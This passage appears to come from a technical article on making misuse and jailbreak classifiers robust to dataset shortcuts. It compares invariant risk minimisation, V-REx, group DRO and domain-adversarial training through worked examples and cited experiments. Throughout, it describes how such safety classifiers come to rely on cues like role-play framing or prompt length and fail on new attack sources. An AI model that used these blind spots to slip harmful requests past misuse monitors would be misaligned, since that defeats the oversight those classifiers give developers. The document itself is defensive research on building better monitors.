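A classifier that uses only framing scores 85% on the pooled data, compared with 75% for one that uses the stable cue, so a classifier trained on the pooled data learns to rely on framing. The framing classifier's accuracy falls to 10% on the new source, which could be a storytelling site or one where attackers have stopped using role-play.

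The weights in the table are log-odds. If a cue agrees with the label in a share p of prompts, its best weight is ln(p / (1 − p)). For framing, this is ln 9 = 2.20 in source A and ln 4 = 1.39 in source B. No single weight for framing is best in both sources, so framing fails IRM's constraint. The stable cue meets the constraint because its best weight is ln 3 = 1.10 in both sources.

To compute the IRMv1 penalty, let θ be the weight on a cue. The classifier gives a score of +θ when the cue is present and −θ when it is absent. It therefore assigns a probability of σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) to the label that the cue points to. With the standard log loss, the slope in a source where the cue agrees with the label in a share p of prompts is

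θ · (σ(θ) − p).

Pooled training gives framing a weight of ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73, so σ(θ) = 0.85. The slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in source A and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087 in source B. The two slopes average to zero, so pooled training leaves the weight unchanged, but the penalty squares each slope and is about 0.0075 in each source. For the stable cue, σ(1.10) is 0.75, so the slope and the penalty are zero in both sources.

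Framing fits the training data better than the stable cue does, so the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. Framing's losses are 0.336 in source A and 0.509 in source B, a total of 0.845. The stable cue's loss is 0.562 in each, a total of 1.125. Framing's total is therefore 0.279 lower before the penalty, which adds 0.0150 × λ to it. The stable cue has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.279 / 0.0150, or about 18.6. If training can also adjust the weight on framing to reduce the penalty, the threshold rises to about 19.5.

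If framing now agrees with the label 85% of the time in both sources, its best weight is 1.73 in each, so both slopes are zero at that weight and the penalty vanishes. Framing still has the lower loss, so the classifier will use it however large λ is, and the classifier's accuracy on the new source is again 10%. The pooled data have hardly changed, but IRM can penalise framing only when its relationship with the label differs between sources, and here it no longer does.

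A real classifier can combine the two cues, and Kamath and colleagues work through this case with the same percentages and a squared-error loss. When the cues conflict, the pooled classifier follows the shortcut, while IRM and the strict form of IRMv1 both produce classifiers that use only the stable cue.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, an image task they devised. The classifier must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped. The digit's shape is the stable cue and its colour is the shortcut. A classifier trained on the pooled data scored 87.4% on the training sources and 17.1% on a new source. One trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. The best possible classifier that ignores colour would score 75% on both.

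That comparison makes IRM look better than it would in practice. As Kamath and colleagues note, the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by their accuracy on the new source, and a developer would not have data from that source. In the worked example, framing scores 85% on fresh prompts from sources A and B and the stable cue scores 75%, so a developer who picks λ by accuracy on those prompts will pick one that is too small. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ. Grunenwald and colleagues tried values from 50 to 125 and chose 100 because it did well on test data in which the shortcut was reversed.

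When researchers choose settings without the new source, the advantage can disappear. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) compares methods on a benchmark that chooses settings using only the training sources. On its version of Coloured MNIST, pooled training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. (The benchmark holds out each source in turn, so these scores are not comparable with the 17.1%.)

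### V-REx: equal losses instead of equal classifiers

The same paper introduces variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, which needs only the average loss in each source:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(Φ) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) over Φ.

Here m is the number of sources, Var is the variance of their losses, and β plays the same role as λ. V-REx penalises unequal losses because a classifier using a shortcut will do better in sources where the shortcut is more reliable. It may make the classifier worse on its best source to even out the losses. On the original Coloured MNIST test, V-REx scored 68.7% on the new source, close to IRM's 66.9%. That comparison had the same problem with the choice of settings, and on the stricter benchmark V-REx scored 52.1%.

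In the worked example, the losses for framing are 0.336 and 0.509, a variance of 0.0075, while the stable cue's losses are equal. With the weight on framing held at 1.73, the stable cue gives a lower V-REx objective once β exceeds about 37. But the classifier can also shrink the variance by lowering the weight on framing, which makes it less confident and brings the two losses closer together. If training can do this, the threshold rises to about 90. IRMv1 leaves less room for this, because scores that are too small also produce a slope.

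V-REx also penalises differences in loss that have nothing to do with shortcuts. If one source contains plain requests and another contains requests in a difficult cipher, even a classifier that relies only on stable features will have a higher loss on the cipher source. V-REx may then raise the loss on plain requests to narrow the gap, with no benefit. IRM has the advantage when some sources are harder than others.

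In the paper's experiments, V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of inputs also differed between sources. This was true for all three variants of Coloured MNIST tested, in which the training sources differed in their balance of classes, digits or shades of colour. Attack sources probably differ in both ways, since they vary in difficulty and in the kinds of request they contain, so these results don't show which method is better for misuse classifiers.

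### Group DRO: the worst source first

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group of examples the classifier currently handles worst:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(Φ) over Φ.

Group DRO with each source as a group does not remove the shortcut in the worked example. Framing's higher loss is in source B, where it is 0.500 at the best weight for that source. This is still below the stable cue's loss of 0.562 in both sources, so group DRO selects framing. The result on Coloured MNIST was similar, with 22.3% accuracy on the new source. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training sources, but the new source in the example lies far outside any mixture of A and B.

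Group DRO will choose the stable cue if the developer instead defines one group as benign prompts with role-play. A classifier that treats framing as a sign of harm cannot get its loss on this group below 0.693, the loss from guessing, while one that uses the stable cue still has a loss of 0.562. This assumes that the two cues are independent among benign prompts. But someone must first suspect role-play and mark every prompt that uses it, whereas IRM needs only the name of each prompt's source.

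Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO alone also fails on large networks, because they can fit every training example. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, group DRO has little left to improve. Stopping training early, or penalising large weights more heavily than usual, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points. IRMv1 and V-REx have the same weakness. If a classifier has memorised all its training prompts, its loss is close to zero, and so are the slope that IRMv1 penalises and the variance that V-REx penalises.

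### Domain-adversarial training: hiding the source

Domain-adversarial training is meant to remove information about the source from the features. It attaches two classifiers to the same features, one to predict the label and one to predict the source. A gradient reversal layer sits between the features and the source classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines this layer as leaving its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplying the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. Training therefore improves the source classifier while changing the features to make sources harder to recognise.

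Domain-adversarial training is the wrong remedy for a classifier that recognises datasets, because it targets features that identify the source rather than features whose relationship to the label changes between sources. In the worked example, half the prompts in each source use role-play, so framing alone doesn't reveal the source and the training doesn't penalise it. The sources differ in how framing relates to the label, and the source classifier isn't given the label.

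The method can also remove useful features. If one red-team campaign asks mostly about weapons and another mostly about fraud, the topic reveals the source, and training will push the classifier to discard information about topic. This is a practical concern for misuse classifiers, because Fomin found that the directions that identify datasets overlap with those the misuse probe uses.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a further problem, which arises when 50% of examples in one source are positive and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, the classifier must flag the same share of each. A classifier that is perfect on the first source flags half of the second and misses at least 40% of its examples. (The paper puts accuracy there at 20% at most, but the correct ceiling appears to be 60%.)

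A conditional version matches the features separately for each label. In the example, it would penalise the use of framing, because 90% of harmful prompts use role-play in one source and 80% in the other. It would also penalise any harmless difference in the kinds of harmful request each source contains. IRM allows such differences as long as the features predict the label equally well in both sources.

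### Building sources from attack data

IRM needs training datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, but many attack datasets contain only one. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin used for leave-one-source-out tests, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. In a dataset with only one class, the best classifier gives every prompt that label, whatever its features. The same classifier can be best in both an all-malicious and an all-benign dataset only if no feature value occurs in both, which means that the features must reveal which dataset a prompt came from.

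With single-class sources, IRM's constraint favours the shortcut it is supposed to remove. IRMv1 does not prevent this. If a classifier recognises an all-malicious dataset and gives every prompt in it a score of 10, the slope is only about 0.0005 in size, so both the loss and the penalty are negligible. Single-class datasets also lead to shortcuts in pooled training. Of the 14 shortcuts that Fomin found among the Llama probe's top features, 11 came from three all-malicious datasets.

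Each source therefore needs its own benign prompts, and choosing them is a large part of the work. If 90% of the harmful prompts in a source use role-play and a developer adds an equal number of benign prompts, the reliability of role-play as a sign of harm depends on how many of those benign prompts also use it.

| Share of benign prompts that use role-play | Chance that a role-play prompt is harmful |
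|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

If the developer uses the first mix in every source, role-play looks stable and IRM keeps it as a cue. Using the first mix in one source and the second in another would give IRM the contrast it needs. If every source has the third mix, role-play doesn't help even a classifier trained on the pooled data. Rao and colleagues built this kind of balance into their data. This weakens the case for IRM, because a developer who can collect enough benign role-play prompts to expose the shortcut may be able to collect enough to remove it. IRM is more useful when the developer has a few sources with different mixes but doesn't know which cue to balance.

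Benign prompts can also create shortcuts. Fomin's benign datasets include company emails from Enron, general-knowledge questions and requests for technical support. If a developer adds emails to every attack source, an email greeting predicts the benign label in all of them. If only one source gets emails, IRM can't compare the greeting's link to the label across sources. Taking benign prompts from the same channel as the attacks is safer, as is making sure that each style appears with both labels in several sources.

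Kramár and colleagues include legitimate conversations about security in the training data for Google's cyber-misuse probes, so that the subject alone does not trigger a probe. They also take ordinary training traffic from one Google product and test traffic from another, which makes it easier to notice a probe that has only learned the style of the first product.

The proportion of harmful prompts in each source also affects which cues IRM treats as stable. Suppose a cue appears in 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones in every source. If half the prompts in a source are harmful, a prompt with the cue is harmful 75% of the time. If only 10% are harmful, the figure is 25%. IRM would treat this cue as unstable, even though attackers and ordinary users use it at the same rates in both sources. To avoid this, Grunenwald and colleagues keep the class proportions equal across sources.

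Balancing is not always right, though. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the label shapes the text from tasks in which the text determines the label. A user's harmful intent shapes the prompt, which favours balancing. But an annotator's label depends on the text, so the chance of harm given a cue may already be the same in each source before balancing. Suppose that 20% of the prompts in a source have a cue, and that prompts are harmful 75% of the time with the cue and 25% of the time without it. Balancing the classes in that source would raise the 75% to about 85%, making a stable cue look unstable. Misuse datasets contain labels of both kinds, so a developer should check how each source got its labels before resampling it.

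IRM also depends on how the developer divides the data. Two random halves of one dataset have the same shortcuts, so IRM reduces to pooled training. Dividing the data by some property creates differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that an arbitrary split can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. For example, splitting prompts by whether an old filter blocked them would be a bad choice because the filter's decisions depend on many of the same cues as the label. Splitting by red-team campaign, attack method or website is more natural, provided that each group contains both labels.

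Finally, each source must be large enough to measure the slope. In the worked example, the stable cue's true slope is zero, but a small sample will give a different value by chance. With 30 prompts from a source, its squared slope averages about 0.0075, which is as large as the true penalty on framing. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this upward bias by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches instead of squaring one. This estimate is correct on average, but with so few prompts it can still be far off in any one case. With 3,000 prompts, chance adds only about 0.000075 to the squared slope, and the difference between the cues is easy to see.

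## Theory: what invariant training needs from its sources

More data from each source reduces sampling error, but IRM also needs enough sources that differ in the right ways. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) work out how many in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assuming unlimited data from each.

### Counting sources against shortcuts

In their model, each prompt has a label y, which is +1 for harmful and −1 for benign, and two groups of hidden features:

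z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and I means that the features vary independently once the label is known. The stable features, z_c, have the same mean and variance in every source, while the d_e source-dependent features, z_e, have means and variances that differ between sources. The classifier's input text is a function f of both groups of features, and f loses no information. The ideal classifier uses only z_c.

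If f is linear and the number of sources, E, exceeds d_e, then barring coincidences, any linear features that satisfy IRM's constraint don't depend on z_e, and IRM finds the ideal classifier. If f is linear but E is d_e or less, and the sources' means are linearly independent, some features that satisfy the constraint depend on z_e. These have a lower training loss than the ideal classifier, so IRM selects them.

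A small example shows how this happens. Suppose every feature has variance 1 and half the prompts in each source are harmful. The table gives each feature's average in harmful prompts. Its average in benign prompts is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Feature | Source A | Source B | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Role-play | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Odd formatting | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
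| Role-play plus formatting | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Role-play and formatting are each unstable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training sources, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses only this sum is right 92% of the time in training, compared with 84% for one that uses only the stable feature. IRM combines the sum with the stable feature and is right 96% of the time in training but 28% in the new source. If training sources A and B are the same size, pooled training produces exactly the same classifier as IRM.

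A third source would expose the shortcut if role-play and formatting both averaged 0.5 in it, because their averages would sum to 1 instead of 2. It would not expose the shortcut if both averaged 1, because the sum would still be 2.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few sources, a classifier using only source-dependent features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the ideal classifier, if those features predict the label well enough. In their toy calculations, this was possible until the number of sources reached roughly d_e minus the number of stable features.

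### Attack datasets may never satisfy the count

Rosenfeld and colleagues do not discuss attack data, but their result suggests a problem. Suppose every dataset has at least one formatting signature of its own, such as a stock opening line or a particular way of numbering steps. Ten datasets then have at least ten source-dependent features, on top of shared ones such as role-play. Each new dataset adds at least one more, so the number of datasets, E, never exceeds the number of source-dependent features, d_e.

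This inference depends on several assumptions. The data must roughly fit the linear model, with both labels present in every source. Each signature must help predict the label within its own dataset, for instance because the attacks share a template that the benign prompts lack. Each signature must also be a separate dimension, not a new mixture of existing ones. The accuracy of Fomin's dataset classifier doesn't establish that the signatures are separate dimensions, because a handful of features could distinguish 18 datasets.

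Even if the assumptions hold, adding datasets may help. Suppose that each signature predicts the label with 98% accuracy in its own dataset and is random noise in the others. The sum of all the signatures satisfies IRM's constraint, but each extra dataset adds noise. With four datasets the sum is right 84% of the time, and with 100, 58%, so the shortcut weakens but doesn't disappear. Adding datasets may help less with real templates. If a template never appears outside its own dataset, it adds no noise to the others, and "contains any known template" remains a strong shortcut.

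A developer can avoid some of this by standardising the formatting before training, or by drawing several sources from one collection process so that they share a signature but differ in their use of role-play. But if the shared signature predicts the label equally well in every source, IRM will treat it as stable.

The number of sources needed also depends on the training method. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) presents a method that estimates which dimensions are source-dependent and needs about d_e/k + 1 sources for k classes. With two classes that carry independent information, this method could work if each dataset adds one new signature, but not if each adds two. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) proves that, for another method, the number of sources needed grows more slowly than the number of source-dependent features. In principle, that method could work with any fixed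 number of new signatures per dataset. However, the proof assumes a linear model with fairly special properties, which real prompts are unlikely to have.

### Far from the training sources

If f is not linear, having more sources than source-dependent features no longer guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that looks invariant in training but elsewhere behaves like one trained on pooled data. They draw a ball around each source's typical values of the source-dependent features. The classifier uses only stable features inside these balls and all features outside them.

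If there are 100 source-dependent features, each with a variance of 1, balls with a radius of about 14 contain all but at most four in a million training prompts. The classifier violates IRM's constraint only on the prompts outside the balls, and the penalty shrinks with the square of their share, so the training objective is nearly the same for this classifier as for the ideal one.

A new source far from the training sources falls outside the balls. With ten training sources and a new one at least 45 units from all of them, the classifier classifies more than 99.9% of the new prompts as one trained on pooled data would. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

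The theorem proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Still, its existence makes a low training loss and penalty weak evidence that a classifier will ignore shortcuts in an unfamiliar source. The same problem affects V-REx and similar methods. The problem goes away if the training sources cover the whole range of possible sources, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that pooled training or group DRO should then do just as well.

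### Shortcuts that pass the gradient test

These results concern IRM's original constraint, or a penalty that checks the whole classifier. IRMv1's weaker slope test allows more shortcuts. Kamath and colleagues show this with two binary cues. The stable cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in every source. The shortcut agrees with it 80% of the time in one training source, 75% in the other and 10% in a new source. Scores run from about −1 for benign to +1 for harmful, and the loss is half the squared error. "Strict IRMv1" means IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty.

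| | Pooled training | IRM | Strict IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when both cues indicate harm | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Score when only the stable cue does | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in the new source | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Raising λ makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut, because it moves the classifier from the pooled solution towards the strict one. Adding sources doesn't help either if the shortcut agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in every source.

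All three classifiers are right 90% of the time in the new source if they flag every prompt with a positive score. The difference between them matters when an operator sets a higher threshold to limit false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the pooled and strict IRMv1 classifiers flag only prompts with both cues. In the new source, they flag 9% of harmful prompts and 9% of benign ones, so their flags don't help distinguish the two. The IRM classifier flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones.

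In practice the damage may be smaller. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Coloured MNIST with the same percentages, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same loss on the new source.

Kamath and colleagues also show that a truly invariant classifier may not be the best one. If two features are each stable but cannot be combined into a stable classifier, IRM uses the one with the lower training loss, even though the other may perform better on the worst new source.

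### When the text settles the label

IRM has a different problem if the stable features contain all the information the text gives about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call such features fully informative. They argue that most human-labelled datasets are like this, because people label the content and ignore the background. Labels would fit this description if an annotator judged what each prompt asks for, but less well if they were based on where the prompt came from.

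Suppose a prompt is harmful exactly when the stable cue is present, and role-play usually accompanies that cue. Each cue has the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. A classifier adds 2 points for the stable cue and 1 for role-play, and flags any prompt scoring above 1.5. It makes no training errors, so it satisfies IRM's constraint of being optimal in every source, if optimality is measured by error rate. Even infinitely many such sources would not rule it out. But if a new source has more elaborate role-play, with a value of 2, the classifier will flag harmless role-play.

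Ahuja and colleagues propose an information bottleneck, which chooses the classifier whose output contains the least information from among the accurate ones that satisfy the constraint. Their practical version is the IRMv1 loss plus a penalty on the variance of the scores. In the example, the classifier can reduce that variance by ignoring role-play, without making more errors.

The table shows average error rates on two of their artificial tests, with and without the bottleneck.

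| Stable features | Sources | Pooled | IRM | Pooled with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 46% | 2% | 43% |
| Partly informative | 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Partly informative | 6 | 33% | 14% | 26% | 19% |

The bottleneck works well with pooled training when the stable features are fully informative. IRM helps when they are partly informative, but only with six sources, and those results varied widely between runs. In theory, the combined method should succeed in both cases, but it failed with six sources and fully informative features.

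A bottleneck alone can also favour a shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on two stable cues together, but a single shortcut predicts it better. The shortcut contains less information, so the bottleneck keeps it and discards the stable cues. Misuse classifiers could plausibly face the same risk, because a jailbreak template is probably much simpler to represent than harm.

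If the training sources contain only clearly harmful and clearly benign requests, many boundaries separate the two groups perfectly, and nothing in the data indicates which one is right. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in this situation, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error on every new source. For example, a new source might contain borderline requests about household chemicals, which these boundaries could classify differently.

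### Conditions under which IRM succeeds

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linear features or bell curves. They consider all possible sources in which a fixed set of stable features has the same relation to the label. For a classifier trained with the usual log loss, IRM minimises the loss in the worst of these sources if four conditions hold:

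- Any representation that is stable across the training sources is stable across all sources.
- The training sources together cover every value of the true stable features.
- The learned representation has at least as many dimensions as the true stable features.
- At least two labels remain possible whatever the values of the stable features.

A developer can satisfy the condition on dimensions by using a large enough network. The condition on labels excludes cases where the stable features fully determine the label. For a misuse classifier, covering every value would require training examples of every kind of harm that might appear later.

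Toyota and Fukumizu's theorem depends mainly on the condition that the training sources reveal every unstable feature. They leave open when this condition holds in their general setting. The theorem also assumes that training solves the original IRM problem exactly, so it does not cover IRMv1.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives a more concrete answer for the simpler case in which researchers measure the variables directly and know that the process producing the label never changes. If the sources vary enough, a set of variables is stable across them exactly when it includes all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. The sources must change the relation between the label and every set that includes an effect, and also between the label and every set that omits a direct cause. Sources can meet either requirement without the other.

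If the label is the user's harmful intent, role-play is an effect of that intent, because attackers add it to disguise what they want. It will pass the stability test unless its relationship to intent differs in some source. Comment length could pass the same way.

But the request itself is also an effect of the user's intent, so a misuse classifier that discarded every effect would have no input. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which a stable effect is the best available predictor.

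| Classifier | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses only a stable effect | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Using the effect is safe only if the process that produces it stays the same, and no amount of training data can prove that it will. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which processes may change, and then calculate the worst error consistent with those assumptions and the data. For a misuse classifier, the assumptions would have to include what attackers can change in a prompt while keeping the harmful request.

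### When the useful relation changes too

IRM can also remove useful features. Suppose one developer's policy classifies requests for exploit code as harmful and another's allows them for security research. The relation between the request and the label differs between these sources, so IRM discards a feature that both developers need.

Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, suggest dividing the sources into groups and applying IRM within each. In their example, the outcome is

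y = x₁ + c·x₂ + noise,

where c is +1 in some sources and −1 in others. A further variable, x₃, is an effect of y. IRM across all sources keeps only x₁. If researchers group the sources by the value of c, IRM keeps x₁ and x₂ in each group and still discards x₃.

Grouping sources by labelling policy would be a natural choice for misuse data, since developers usually know the policy. Without that information, the work of finding the right groups grows exponentially with the number of sources. Grouping also worsens the counting problem, because 12 sources under three policies average four per group. Choraria and colleagues expect pooled training to beat both versions of IRM in the simplified setting they analyse, where every available feature is a genuine cause.

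Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use unlabelled prompts from the new source instead. They split the chance of each label into a part that stays the same and a part that changes:

P(label y | features x, source e) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every source, so a developer can learn it from labelled training data. The function ψₑ differs between sources, but the developer can estimate it without labels.

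This would help with the cue described earlier, which appears in 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones but looks unstable to IRM when the share of harmful prompts varies. Suppose the cue appears in 30% of prompts in a new chat log, and let h be the share that are harmful. Then

0.75h + 0.25(1 − h) = 0.30,

so h is 10%. A prompt with the cue is therefore harmful 25% of the time in this log, and the developer has worked this out without labelling any of it.

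The calculation fails if attackers change how often they use the cue. If the cue now appears in only 40% of harmful prompts, and 10% of prompts are still harmful, it appears in 26.5% of the log, and the same equation estimates that only 3% of prompts are harmful. The method suits changes in who uses a system better than changes in how attackers write. Goddard and Xiang tested it on simulated data and on measurements from an optical device, not on text.

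### Penalty strength and small samples

Even with suitable sources, a developer has to choose how strongly to penalise instability. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) analyses what happens to a shortcut as the penalty grows. It uses a small model in which each feature's weight is the product of two trainable numbers, and applies mathematics that physicists developed for phase transitions, such as iron losing its magnetism when heated.

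Some penalties remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when λ exceeds

(a²/μ − μ)/γ,

where a measures how well the feature predicts the label, γ measures how much it varies between sources, and μ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights. If two features predict the label equally well and one varies twice as much, it disappears at half the strength. There is therefore a range of λ that removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature, as long as the shortcut's threshold is lower.

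V-REx instead shrinks a shortcut gradually, and some of it remains at any finite penalty strength λ. In the simplest version of this kind of penalty, the remaining weight is proportional to 1/(m + λγ), where m depends on the ordinary training loss. If γ equals m, setting λ to 9 leaves a tenth of the original weight and setting it to 99 leaves a hundredth.

Wang, He and Cui predict that IRM behaves less regularly. Reliance on a feature may rise and fall as λ grows, then drop sharply at large values. Group DRO may leave a fixed amount of the shortcut however strong the setting, and domain-adversarial training may give very different results from run to run. Experiments with the small model and with simple neural networks broadly matched these predictions. So a developer who finds that a moderate λ helps can't assume that a larger one will help more.

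The safe range for the penalty is narrower when sources are small. In the same experiments, increasing the penalty damaged the stable features sooner with 256 examples per source than with 8,192. Kamath and colleagues give a more extreme example with three sources, in each of which the stable cue agrees with the label 75% of the time. When they shift these percentages by up to half a point, about the sampling error to expect from several thousand prompts, strict IRMv1 finds no useful classifier that satisfies the constraint exactly and gives every prompt a score of zero. A finite penalty can tolerate such errors, so λ should increase only as the amount of data increases.

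The smallest source may limit how well invariant training works. In Patel's analysis, its sample size is the one that matters, because the method has to estimate the relation between features and label accurately in every source. The estimation error also usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Statistical tests of stability are also unreliable. Two natural designs that should have rejected truly stable sets 5% of the time rejected them 49% and 100% of the time.

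A recent guarantee for small samples offers little help with new attack sources. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies ordinary training with a complexity penalty, not IRM. Its bound on how much worse a classifier does on new sources than in training has two parts. The first shrinks as the developer adds data. The second is the product of 2√2, the largest possible loss, and the average distance between the training sources and the new ones. That distance runs from 0, for identical sources, to about 0.83, for sources with nothing in common.

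Once the average distance exceeds about 0.35, the second part of the bound alone is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The distance between attack datasets is probably greater than that, given how easily Fomin's classifier distinguished them. Adding more prompts from the same sources would not reduce their distance from the next dataset.

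## Experiments on text with known shortcuts

Experiments can show how IRM behaves on real text, where none of these guarantees clearly applies. Researchers usually choose a shortcut, build two training sources in which it predicts the label to different degrees, and reverse its correlation with the label in the test data. A classifier that relies on the shortcut then does badly on the test, and the researchers know the shortcut is the cause. None of the experiments below used jailbreaks, but the first is similar because it involves a classifier that flags harmful text.

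### Toxic comments about demographic groups

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) applied IRM to reader comments from news sites, which human annotators had labelled for toxicity. About 28% of the comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier trained on the pooled data could therefore learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

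The researchers made this link stronger in the training data. In every source, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. Whether a comment mentioned the group matched its toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training source and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test comments. A pre-trained language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on these numbers, much as one would train a probe. They repeated the experiment for four groups. The table shows accuracy.

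| Group mentioned | Pooled, training distribution | IRM, training distribution | Pooled, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| People with a mental illness or learning disability | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

IRM gained 5 to 10 points on the reversed test for three groups and nothing for the fourth. For comments about Black people, it raised the classifier's score from just below 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 58%. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier that ignored the group entirely would score about 80%, the score of a similar classifier on comments that mention no demographic group. By that estimate, IRM closed less than a third of the gap to 80%.

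IRM also reduced the average difference in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments, from 49.6 points with pooled training to 29.8 points, which is still large.

Pooled training scored above the 10% that a classifier using only the shortcut would have scored. One reason may be that a comment can refer to a group in many ways, so the mention is hard to read from the numbers. When the researchers added an explicit yes-or-no indicator of the mention, pooled training lost between 8 and 16 points on the reversed test, while IRM lost between 1.5 and 6. IRM was therefore more useful when the shortcut was easier to use, and it now led by 10 points for the fourth group.

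### Comment length as a stable cue

Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM's classifier was relying on comment length. To check, they represented each comment as either the sum or the average of standard vectors for its words. The sum tends to grow with the number of words, whereas the average does not. Both versions included the explicit group indicator. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups.

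| Comment represented by | Pooled, training distribution | IRM, training distribution | Pooled, reversed test | IRM, reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of its words | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average of its words | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

With length hidden, IRM's score fell to 50% even on the training distribution, so its classifier had learned nothing useful. The score for pooled training fell to 12%, close to what a classifier would score using only the group mention. Adragna and colleagues conclude that length was probably the stable cue behind IRM's earlier gains.

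That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. An average of word lists still contains information about insults, so something in it probably predicts toxicity in a stable way. Averaging also makes the numbers much smaller. Since the classifiers were penalised for large weights, this would make the text harder to use than the indicator, which is always 0 or 1. Matching toxic and non-toxic comments by length would be a cleaner test.

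IRM's objective allows a classifier to rely on comment length if length predicts toxicity equally well in both sources. Adragna and colleagues built both sources from the same collection of comments and varied only the link between group and label. Most other features of that collection would therefore look stable, whether or not they had anything to do with harm. They expect their classifier to do worse on Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

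The same could happen with attack data. Role-play jailbreaks include a story, so they may be longer than ordinary questions in every red-team campaign. IRM would then not discourage the classifier from using length as a cue. The resulting classifier might flag a long contract that someone pastes in and let through a one-line harmful request.

### Three ways to create a shortcut

The most direct recent evidence on IRM and text comes from Grunenwald and colleagues. The small frozen model in their experiments was DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters and produces 768 numbers for each text. Their three tasks were to judge whether readers found a book review helpful, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each dataset had 87,000 to 128,000 texts.

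The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated features.** The label determines an added word. In the book reviews, "moon" or "sun" appears before common words such as "the". It matches the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding.** A hidden factor influences both the label and the added word. The word tracks this factor with an error rate of 1% in one source and 10% in the other.
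- **Selection bias.** The researchers choose texts in which an existing feature goes with the label. For example, 70% of the film descriptions in one source, and 90% in the other, are long romances or short thrillers.

The test data reversed each shortcut. The table shows accuracy on these tests, with pooled training before the arrow and IRM after it.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
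|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM scored higher in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. It scored 2 to 12 points lower on the training distribution, as expected from a method that discards a useful cue.

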